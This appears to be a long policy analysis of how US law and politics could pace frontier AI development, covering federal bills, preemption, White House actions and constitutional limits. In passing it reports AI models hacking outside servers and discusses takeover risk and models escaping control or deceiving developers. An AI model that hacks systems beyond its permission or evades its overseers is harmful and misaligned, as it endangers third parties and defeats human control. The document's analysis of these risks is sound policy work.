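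Narayanan and Kapoor therefore object to policies that try to keep powerful AI in few hands. Such policies become harder to enforce as the technology gets cheaper, and a society that relied on them has no other protection if they fail. Restriction also leaves everyone dependent on a handful of companies. They would rather build resilience, the ability to absorb harm from any source, through secure software, strong institutions, many competing developers, and people who know how to use AI defensively. They support transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers because these reduce uncertainty whichever view of AI turns out to be right.

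Epoch's test fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, since models with impressive scores failed at a real research project. But slow adoption protects people less from models that can do harm before anyone adopts them. The prototype that attacked Hugging Face had no customers. AI companies also start using their own models for research almost as soon as they have them, so the decades of adjustment that Narayanan and Kapoor describe do not apply inside those companies.

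Resilience also works better against some dangers than others. Developers can use a new model to find and fix software flaws before attackers have access to the model. Fist and Khan doubt that a similar approach would work in biology, because it may be impossible to produce and distribute protection in time to stop an engineered virus. Resilience is worth funding under any policy, but someone who takes the danger of engineered viruses seriously will also want development limits.

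### Would regulators make things worse?

Dean Ball, who helped design some of the disclosure rules that later became law, has long opposed binding rules on how companies build models. He doubts that officials understand the technology well enough to write good rules, and he fears that rules written early will lock in mistaken assumptions. A statute is hard to repeal once an agency enforces it and companies have adapted to it.

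Recent history supports him. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, the same month that OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Epoch AI's index rises by 14 points a year with reasoning models, compared with 6 for other models. Much of the extra ability comes from the later stages of training and from letting a model think for longer in use. Strict limits tied to the size of the initial training run would have targeted that stage just as it was becoming less important. A newer example is SB 53's incident rule, which, as the state reads it, did not cover the Hugging Face attack.

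Officials also have lopsided incentives. If a regulator approves a model that then causes a disaster, everyone knows whom to blame, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if the regulator had approved another model sooner.

There are two good replies to Ball. First, legislators can make a rule temporary or let an agency adjust its numbers, which reduces the danger of lock-in but not the need for competent staff. Second, waiting can also lead to bad rules. Fist and Khan expect that if automated research turns dangerous, the public will demand action and politicians may rush through badly designed or draconian measures. A government with experience of a moderate rule would probably respond better than one that starts during an emergency. Ball himself now favours having private bodies verify companies' safety plans, so he and the supporters of limits disagree more about who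 should set the standards, and how soon, than about oversight.

Concerns about power also support arguments both for and against binding rules. A government that can forbid a training run can use that power against a company it dislikes, or keep the best models for itself. Fixed costs and caps may also protect today's leading companies from new competitors. But Fist and Khan point out that automated research without limits could also concentrate power, if one company keeps to itself a model far better than any available to the public and uses it for hacking, persuasion or profit. They note that the United Fruit Company successfully lobbied for a military coup in Guatemala without such tools.

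Which danger a rule increases depends on its details. If a company needs a licence to release a model, it has its best system to itself while the public waits. A waiting period before the company may use a new model for AI research narrows that gap in access, because it restricts the company but not its customers.

### Should company leaders set the terms?

In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) attacked Amodei's plan on different grounds. Karpf favours regulation and believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but he objects that the head of the company leading the race is proposing the rules for it, and that every proposal benefits Anthropic. For example, a law requiring outside evaluators would cost Anthropic little, because it already has them. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

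This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Karpf thinks evaluators with desks at Anthropic would be captured too. If they earn far less than the engineers beside them, he argues, they will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. If they earn as much, the money will have to come from people with a stake in the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001, and argues that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can punish the banks.

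Karpf overstates his case when he says Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. Amodei's essay also called on governments to require evaluators at every frontier company, and in November he asked Congress for legislation. But Karpf is right to be suspicious of the details. For example, Amodei's suggested wait of 60 to 90 days would be a much smaller burden on Anthropic than the AI Futures Project's nine months.

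It is fairer to judge a rule by whether it would still bind its sponsor when obeying it became expensive, and whether someone else sets its numbers, than by who proposed it. Anthropic's 14-day wait fails both tests because the company chose the period and can drop it. SB 27 does better because a legislator wrote it and a court could enforce it, but its most important numbers are still blank, and companies will lobby over them.

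### Why some people think limits are too weak

Other critics think tramlines allow far too much. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to development, make the fullest case for this view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that nobody can choose an AI system's exact goals, because developers train systems rather than design them piece by piece. They also argue that tests on weaker models cannot show how a superintelligent one will behave once it can escape control, and that people would get only one attempt to get it right. In their view, a slower route to superintelligence would only delay human extinction a little, so governments should halt development until someone solves the problem.

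Estimates from people who favour limits lend this some support. The AI Futures Project guesses that good regulation could cut the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to around 40%. That is still far more risk than almost anyone would accept, whereas a ban that held would keep the risk close to zero while it lasted.

A ban might not hold. Suppose it would remove the risk if it held but leave the risk at 75% if it failed. It would be safer than well-run limits, which leave the risk at about 40%, only if its chance of holding was above 47%, since 0.53 × 75% is about 40%. Limits can fail too. If they had a 70% chance of working and otherwise left the risk at 75%, the average risk under them would be about 50%, and a ban would be safer if its chance of holding was above about 33%.

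These figures come from one group's guesses, and they leave out what people would lose by going without better AI. A ban might also be worse than no ban if only careful developers obeyed it. Still, the calculation shows that the two camps disagree about whether governments could enforce a halt. Many supporters of limits doubt it, even though they accept that the danger is extreme.

They also disagree about what researchers would do with the time. Amodei thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, which they could keep studying during a halt. But if the dangerous behaviour appears only in more capable systems, somebody would have to build those systems to study it, and Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody would survive that.

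Tramlines would create some of what a ban would require, such as accurate records of who has which chips and inspectors who know how to read them. People who want a ban therefore have a practical reason to support tramlines first. They hesitate mainly because weak tramlines could persuade the public that the government had dealt with the problem.

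## What stands in the way in Congress and the White House?

Congress has not passed a law that requires frontier developers to disclose safety information or limits what they may build. Members of both parties, companies and advocacy groups have proposed disclosure rules, but the main federal plans would not restrict the pace of development. The White House has held back at least two models and persuaded six companies to sign a voluntary accord. The hardest dispute so far has been over which state laws a federal law would override.

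### What the main plans would require

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act for public comment. Its supporters gave different reasons for backing it. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Trahan cites growing threats to security, safety and jobs, while the Republican Erin Houchin warns that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could cause the US to fall behind China. The draft is 269 pages long, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and much of it covers other subjects, such as schools and labour statistics.

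The part on frontier models borrows heavily from California's SB 53. Developers would publish the same kinds of document and meet the same deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but they would report to CAISI, the federal body that evaluates AI models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an incident would count even if it caused no harm. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face, which it did not have to report under California's rules. But the draft leaves out the state laws' category for models that deceive their developers.

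The draft exceeds California's law most in its audit requirements. Large developers would have to hire a federally licensed auditor within a year of the bill's passage and every six months after that. The auditor would judge both whether the company had followed its own framework and whether its precautions were adequate. The Commerce Department could also set a minimum quality for published documents, which would let it demand more than California's law does. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the example of Elon Musk's xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its practices only in cursory terms.

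CAISI would get $100 million a year for this work and could seek fines of up to $1 million a day. However, Bullock finds no clear penalty for a developer whose auditor concludes that its safeguards are inadequate. CAISI could punish a developer for refusing to hire an auditor, but one that did hire an auditor could perhaps fail the audit every six months and keep training. Trahan's office has signalled that it might fix this.

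OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law two days before the draft came out. The blueprint would require a CAISI evaluation before each frontier release, annual outside audits and public safety reports. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Fatima Khan (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release under this plan. If CAISI missed a deadline, the company could release the model without waiting for the result. The evaluation would therefore constrain companies only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to finish on time, and even then a bad result would put pressure on a company mainly through publicity and the threat of lawsuits. Anthropic's plan, published the same month, would let the government block models that failed.

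Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed stricter rules in August. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would have the government set minimum standards for every developer's safety framework, and no revision could reduce the public's margin of safety. Federal examiners would test the models and inspect the companies. Private auditors could take over some of this work once there were enough good ones. Their fees would pass through a fund controlled by the regulator, and the government would choose one of each company's two auditors.

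ARI would also make companies report on how they are automating their research, both every quarter and within four business days of any major change. The reports would include the share of computing power that AI systems use to work autonomously and the share of those systems' output that people check.

| | Great American AI Act, June draft | OpenAI's blueprint | ARI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
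| Companies covered | Revenue above $50 million and a model above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties for larger ones | Frontier developers, with no threshold given | At least $100 million a year spent on training, and a model of at least 10²⁶ operations |
| Who sets the safety standard | Mostly the company; Commerce sets minimum quality for documents | CAISI, with companies' help | A federal regulator |
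| Who checks | Licensed private auditors | CAISI and private auditors | Federal examiners, later with private auditors |
| Power to stop a company | None that is clear | None before release | Yes, including during development |
| State laws | Overrides laws on AI development for three years | Overrides laws on the same frontier risks | Federal compliance counts only where federal law is at least as strict |

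None of the three plans limits the pace of development or the computing power a company may use. The draft and OpenAI's blueprint provide only for disclosure, auditing and testing. ARI's framework comes closest to tramlines because each company would have to state in advance the conditions under which it would stop, and those conditions would have to meet federal standards. If the company and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or deployment would halt until they resolved the disagreement.

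In an emergency, ARI would also let named senior officials order an immediate halt to work such as a training run. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government asked, the halt would stay in force while the judge considered the case, up to a fixed limit. To grant the extension, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

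This power suits cases where a model is breaking into other companies' servers. It would do little about a company whose research was getting faster every month, because officials could rarely prove that severe harm was imminent. To slow such a company, a government would also need something like a waiting period or a cap on computing power.

### Which state laws would Congress override?

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Companies want it because they would rather follow one set of rules than several, and many Republicans want it because they think state laws will slow American companies down. In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national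 AI framework to preempt states*. The framework would let states keep general laws against fraud and laws to protect children and consumers.

Congress has rejected broad preemption twice. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Republicans tried to add a similar block to the annual defence bill but gave up, as *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports. Both measures would have removed state rules and put little in their place.

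The Obernolte–Trahan draft has a narrower preemption and offers federal rules in exchange. For three years, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", but they could still regulate what happens after deployment. The draft would almost certainly preempt the main frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, and its federal rules would replace most of what those laws do.

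The draft defines "development" broadly, to include choosing a model's training objectives, training or fine-tuning it, and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. Bullock lists other laws that the draft would almost certainly preempt, including a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also preempt laws on children's chatbots. These laws apply to the companies that operate chatbots, but if a company can comply only by retraining its model, a court may decide that the law really regulates development.

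Bullock bases this on how courts have read similar statutes. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, California had banned the sale of certain pork, and federal law barred the state from regulating slaughterhouses. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because in effect it regulated slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, a state could not get around the draft by letting companies train a model however they liked and then forbidding them to sell it.

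The draft would probably also block the cap on research computing in California's SB 27, since almost any reading would count such a cap as a rule about development. If Congress passed the draft in early 2027, California could not enforce the cap until 2030, and the draft would not replace it with a federal limit. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right, a limit would matter most during those three years. Someone who expects slower progress has less reason to worry about a law that expires in 2030.

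Under OpenAI's version, which it calls "reverse federalism", states try out the rules, then Congress adopts them nationally and stops the states from writing their own on the same risks. Fatima Khan objects mainly to the timing. Congress can override state laws with one sentence of legislation, but CAISI would need years to develop tests for loss of control or recursive self-improvement. If preemption began in 2027 and the tests were ready in 2029, companies would have neither state rules nor a working federal replacement for two years. Khan also expects years of lawsuits over what counts as the same risk.

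ARI would avoid the gap by comparing the laws one duty at a time. Obeying a federal rule would satisfy a state rule on the same conduct only if the federal rule protected the public at least as well. Suppose federal law gave Larkspur, the invented company from earlier sections, 15 days to report an incident that New York requires it to report within 72 hours. Larkspur would still have to meet New York's deadline under ARI's proposal, but probably only the federal one under the Obernolte–Trahan draft.

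ARI's approach gives companies much less of the uniformity they want, because any state could pass something stricter. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* goes further and opposes letting a federal bill preempt state frontier laws unless it includes binding standards, government-backed checks and a procedure for restricting dangerous models. Neither the June draft nor OpenAI's blueprint would meet those conditions.

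### What the White House has done without Congress

President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws by executive order as well as through Congress. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify those it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money, though the order could not repeal any of the laws.

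The administration became more worried about frontier models after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, in April 2026. An order in early June set up a voluntary programme in which companies let the government test their models before release. The National Security Agency leads the testing, which focuses on cyberattacks.

Ten days later the government used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had no practical way to separate them from its other users, so it had to withdraw public access altogether. The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI calls the result a de facto licensing scheme.

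These actions weaken the claim that Washington would never restrain an American AI company. But Washington published no criteria and gave the company no hearing, and Bullock doubts that export controls were a sound legal basis. Like a licence to release a product, the actions restricted only access to finished models.

Even the rules of the voluntary programme were confidential. On 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish them. Secrecy may be justified for the hacking tests, since published tests are easier to train for, but it is harder to justify for the procedure, because outsiders need to see the procedure to tell whether the government treats companies equally.

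On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control it asks for:

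- Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it hacks systems it was not supposed to touch.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

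The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord's first layer covers training, so it applies to more of a company's internal work than the June testing programme does. But the accord sets no limits on pace, scale or risk, and it lets each company decide what its controls should achieve.

No law or agency enforces the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The auditors report to each company's own board, which has a duty to shareholders and may not want to delay a profitable model. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An internal team that detects a problem is of limited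 use if executives can ignore it, though a board committee might have reacted differently to the same warnings.

Trump spoke mostly against regulation that day, praising "tremendous self-policing" and vowing not to "stifle" AI. But he also compared the accord to a constitution, and the accord says that putting its measures into law may eventually make sense. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Supporters of a later bill could use the four layers as a model that the biggest companies have already accepted, or opponents could cite them as proof that no bill is necessary.

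### Money and public opinion

Supporters of preemption have large campaign funds. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants a single national standard, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI. The group planned to spend millions of dollars on advertisements against its first major target, Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

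Companies spend far less on lobbying solely about AI. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, which was roughly seven times its 2023 total but about 1% of what Leading the Future later raised in a year. A legislator who supports strict rules therefore has to worry more about advertisements in the next primary than about lobbyists.

Supporters of regulation have money too. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. This division within the industry makes it harder for any one company to speak for it in Congress. The donation also gives opponents of a bill a reason to call it Anthropic's, much as Karpf did with Amodei's pacing plan.

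Political spending has not so far secured federal preemption of state laws. The Senate rejected preemption 99–1 before Leading the Future existed, but an attempt to pass it through the defence bill after the group was formed also failed. But blocking a bill takes less support than passing one, so the same money could be more effective against a federal limit on development than it has been for preemption.

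Polls suggest that voters want more regulation. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Large majorities of both parties agreed. The Pew Research Center found the same year that 58% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little, while 21% worried more that it would regulate too much.

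These surveys are over a year old and predate Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face, so concern has probably grown since. But people who favour safety rules in general may not favour a cap on research computing, which neither question mentioned. AI was also rarely the headline issue in the 2026 midterm campaign (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). Legislators can safely ignore a majority that votes on other issues, especially when a well-funded minority is watching this one closely.

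### Party divisions and the calendar

Disagreement about AI only partly follows party lines. Most support for preemption comes from Republicans, but nearly all of them voted against the 2025 moratorium, and some want to protect state laws on children's safety. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal have sponsored a bill that would require developers to submit advanced systems for federal evaluation before deploying them. Most Democrats want stronger rules, but they disagree about whether to give up state laws in exchange.

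Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the Obernolte–Trahan draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labour. House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock considers it the best federal framework introduced so far but would vote against it as written because of its preemption clause.

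On 23 July the sponsors introduced the frontier provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits, incident reporting and risk assessment, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Separating these provisions from the sections on schools and jobs made them easier to debate, but the House sent the bill to two committees, either of which can delay it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action in the weeks after that referral.

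By September, the pressure to act had grown. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development but might not do so quickly. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until the House had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Two weeks later, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

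Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Congress has little time left to pass it, because all unpassed bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Sponsors must then reintroduce them and restart the committee process.

Democrats will control both chambers in that Congress. They will choose which bills get hearings and can summon company executives to testify, which may produce some disclosure without any new law. Passing a law will still require Republican votes. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Supporters would struggle to find those votes for a bill with no preemption, but adding broad preemption would lose them many Democrats.

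### What each side would have to concede

Republicans and the companies that want one national standard would have to accept narrower preemption. Bullock thinks most opponents in the AI safety community, and many child-safety advocates, would support the draft or stay neutral if it clearly replaced only the state laws on catastrophic risk. The sponsors could make that clear by listing in the bill the kinds of duty it overrides. They could also answer Fatima Khan's objection by keeping each state duty in force until CAISI certified that the federal equivalent was working. Companies would wait longer for uniform rules, but the wait would be a fairly small burden because they already comply with the state laws.

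Companies would also have to accept a regulator that can reject their safeguards. OpenAI's blueprint would not give a regulator that power, though its competitor's would. Without it, mandatory testing would still be an improvement on voluntary testing, but companies would still decide whether their own safeguards are good enough.

Democrats and state officials would have to give up some power they have used well. States have passed three frontier laws while Congress has passed none, and a federal law written in 2027 could become outdated while states were barred from improving on it. It would help to give the preemption clause an early expiry date, and to restore the states' powers if the federal agency missed its deadlines or lost its funding. That is a real possibility under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

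Supporters of tramlines have the hardest choice, because the first federal law will probably contain no limit on development. They would have to decide whether to accept one that only provides better information. It would usually be worth accepting, since audits and reports on automated research would make a later limit much easier to enforce. The exception is a bill that also stops states from imposing limits. Giving up SB 27 and similar measures for three years, with no federal limit or emergency power in return, looks like a bad deal to anyone who thinks dangerous systems could arrive in that time.

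The White House would have to give up discretion. At present it can hold back a model for reasons it does not publish, and it need not act if it favours the company. A statute with criteria, deadlines and judicial review would limit its freedom both to block a model and to do nothing. In return, officials would have a procedure ready the next time a model alarmed them, and would not need to stretch export controls to cover a chatbot.

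## Which US laws could impose such rules, and which could block them?

A president could probably require frontier developers to send confidential reports to the government without new legislation. An order to slow down would be much more likely to fail in court, because no existing statute clearly gives the president that power. Congress could grant it. Congress could also let companies agree among themselves to slow down, which is now risky under antitrust law. But Congress cannot override the First Amendment, and the government may have to pay companies for trade secrets it forces them to make public.

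| Legal problem | Effect on disclosure rules | Effect on development limits | Would a new federal statute solve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clear presidential authority | Small for confidential reports | Serious | Yes |
| Compelled speech | Serious for reports that demand opinions | Probably small | No, but careful drafting helps |
| Trade secrets | Serious for publication, small for confidential reports | Small | Mostly |
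| Antitrust | Small | Serious for agreements among companies | Yes |

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to let the government direct industry during the Korean War. Section 705 lets the president demand information from companies. Title I lets the president tell them which orders to fill first and, in some circumstances, how to use their resources.

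In October 2023, President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act to order the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of the most powerful AI models (Executive Order 14110). The reports were to cover training runs, the security of model weights and the results of safety tests. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, considered the public arguments against the order legally dubious but called the order unusual. Commerce had mostly used section 705 of the act for one-off surveys of defence industries (its last survey of AI was in 1994), whereas Biden wanted reports indefinitely. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on it.

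A future president could use section 705 to ask how a company divides its computing power, which officials would need to know to enforce a cap. The section is less useful for informing the public, because companies can request confidentiality, and officials must then keep the information secret unless the president finds that secrecy would harm national defence. The maximum fine for refusing to answer is only $10,000, though an offender can also go to prison for up to a year.

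Securities law already requires some public disclosure. Companies listed in the United States must report material cyber incidents within four business days, but "material" means important to investors. If a model escaped and damaged someone else's servers at little cost to its developer, the developer might not have to report it.

The most promising language for limiting development is in Title I, which lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defence. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the government could, in theory, allocate scarce chips only to companies that met safety conditions, or order other companies to put different work ahead of frontier models. Read literally, Title I might even let officials tell Larkspur, the invented company from earlier sections, to use 70% of its chips for customers.

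However, presidents have nearly always used the Defense Production Act to get more of something. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes the current administration spending $42 million on a gas pipeline and setting aside up to $425 million for coal plants. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. One exception came in April 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) stopped companies from exporting certain masks and gloves. That order restrained companies, but its purpose was to increase supplies at home.

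Title I also limits the president's power to control the civilian market. The president must first find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot reasonably meet its defence needs in another way. Advanced chips might qualify, but their scarcity would not be a reason for a company to train fewer models on the chips it already has. A bill before Congress would limit such control to one year, with a possible 180-day extension.

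The administration came close to testing Title I on an AI company in February 2026, though for the opposite purpose. Anthropic was refusing to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to make the company tailor its model to the military's needs, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

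Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two demands Hegseth might have made. Supplying the existing model without contractual restrictions would arguably be selling the same product on new terms, which the act's broad wording might allow the government to require. Retraining Claude without its safeguards would look more like making a new product, which the act does not clearly let the government demand. Rozenshtein concludes that an order becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to an existing product. A limit on training would not require a company to supply any product.

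No court settled the question, because the administration apparently dropped the threat within days and instead designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, as Lawfare reported. But a threat can work even if its legal basis is doubtful, since a company may choose to negotiate rather than risk criminal penalties. The White House could probably use such pressure to get a short delay, as it did when it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Such pressure would be a poor basis for a rule that had to last for years and treat every company alike.

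Section 705 and Title I are also due to expire soon. The stopgap in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) extends them only to 11 December 2026.

### Emergency powers and export controls

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), passed in 1977, lets a president block or regulate transactions during a national emergency. The threat behind the emergency must come mainly from outside the United States, and the transaction must involve property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

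The conditions for using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act suit technology that crosses borders. Biden used the act in 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies. Trump tried to use it in 2020 to ban the Chinese-owned app TikTok, but federal judges blocked the ban, partly because the act exempts "informational materials". An AI company might claim the same exemption for a model's weights or outputs, but it is unclear whether a court would agree.

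The conditions fit a domestic training run much less well. If Larkspur's American staff train a model in Texas, the government could cite the company's foreign shareholders, or Chinese spies who might steal the weights, but the danger that Larkspur will lose control of its own model does not come from abroad.

Export controls give officials another way to slow a company down. The government used them in June to restrict access to Claude Fable 5. The Institute for Law & AI explains that showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. If officials imposed controls on an unreleased model, a company might have to take many of its own researchers off the project. But its American staff could keep working, so the delay would depend more on the nationality of the company's employees than on the danger of its work.

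### *Learning Resources* and the major questions doctrine

On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under IEEPA. The act lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Trump argued that this included taxing it, but six of the nine justices disagreed.

They reached that result in two ways. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authority from Congress for major decisions. They noted that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in its half-century, and that Congress normally delegates its tariff powers explicitly and with strict limits. They also refused to exempt emergencies or foreign affairs from the doctrine. The three liberal justices thought an ordinary reading of the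 statute was enough.

A cap on AI training would be hard to defend under the doctrine. It would affect one of the country's largest industries, no president has used these statutes to slow a technology down, and neither statute mentions training runs.

The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) suggests that the doctrine looks weaker after the tariff ruling. That may be true for foreign affairs, but the doctrine could still block a president from limiting domestic AI research. The three dissenters had all joined the majority in *West Virginia v. EPA*, the 2022 decision that used the doctrine against a domestic climate rule. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in his tariff dissent that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. As many as six justices might therefore apply it to an AI cap, and the other three could still reject the cap on an ordinary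 reading of the statute.

The government could reasonably reply that a tariff is a tax and IEEPA never mentions taxes, whereas the Defense Production Act openly lets presidents direct private industry. The outcome is uncertain, but courts still seem more likely to reject a development limit than to uphold it. A reporting requirement is much safer because section 705 expressly covers collecting information and because answering questions leaves a company free to continue its work.

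The AI Futures Project was more optimistic in August, writing that the government could require pacing "today with essentially no further preparation". One reader replied that no law allowed this, and that a new statute would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule.

Both seem too confident. Congress has passed emergency laws within days of a disaster, and rules under the Defense Production Act need only 30 days of public comment, which officials can waive temporarily in urgent cases. But a company could obey under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order, which Rozenshtein notes can sometimes happen within days. An executive order might therefore stop a dangerous training run for a week or two. A nine-month wait for every new model would need a statute. If Congress explicitly authorised the wait, the major questions doctrine would no longer be an obstacle.

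### Does the First Amendment protect companies from disclosure?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts apply one of three tests to a disclosure law:

- The most lenient comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. It covers factual, uncontroversial information about what a company sells. The requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and must not be unduly burdensome.
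- The intermediate test, from *Central Hudson* (1980), applies to other commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than it needs to.
- Strict scrutiny applies to most other compelled speech. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.

The outcome often depends on which test the court chooses. A court might apply a stricter test to a law that required Larkspur to give its opinion on whether its model could cause a catastrophe than to one that required it to state a plain fact, such as that it trained the model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

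Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California show how the First Amendment could block transparency rules. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that online companies assess whether their products exposed children to harmful material and plan how to reduce the risk. Those assessments went to state officials, not the public, so keeping disclosures confidential does not remove the First Amendment problem. A few weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it blocked parts of a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation.

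SB 53 also makes companies assess risks and describe what they do about them, so a developer could cite both cases. The state has good counterarguments: the law lets developers choose their own approach, the state's interest in preventing mass deaths is unusually strong, and the reports mostly concern the safety of the company's own product. The state's position is weakest on the risk that a model will tell someone how to make a weapon, because rules about that risk partly concern what the model says. SB 53 would probably survive a court challenge, but a law that required companies to report only figures and incidents would be more likely to.

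A more recent case concerns another Californian law, AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. The decision is encouraging for disclosure rules, but it is only an early ruling by one trial judge, on a law that mostly requires developers to disclose facts.

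Limits on development, such as a cap on chips, restrict what a company does rather than what it says. Courts usually uphold such rules if they serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and burden speech no more than necessary. A developer could argue that training a model is itself expression, which Rozenshtein calls an unsettled question. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some choices about what an algorithm shows people are protected, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

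The argument would be strongest against a government that told a company which values to train into its model, but it is much weaker against a rule based on chip counts that applies regardless of the views the model expresses.

Congress can reduce a law's First Amendment risk, though it cannot override the Amendment by statute. It could ask for numbers wherever possible, explain why officials need each item, and let companies add their own explanation. It could also make the law's parts separable, so that a court could strike down a requirement to give opinions and leave incident reporting in force.

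### When does disclosure take a trade secret?

A trade secret is valuable information, such as an efficient training method, that a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. The Supreme Court treats trade secrets as property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government may have to compensate a company whose trade secrets it publishes.

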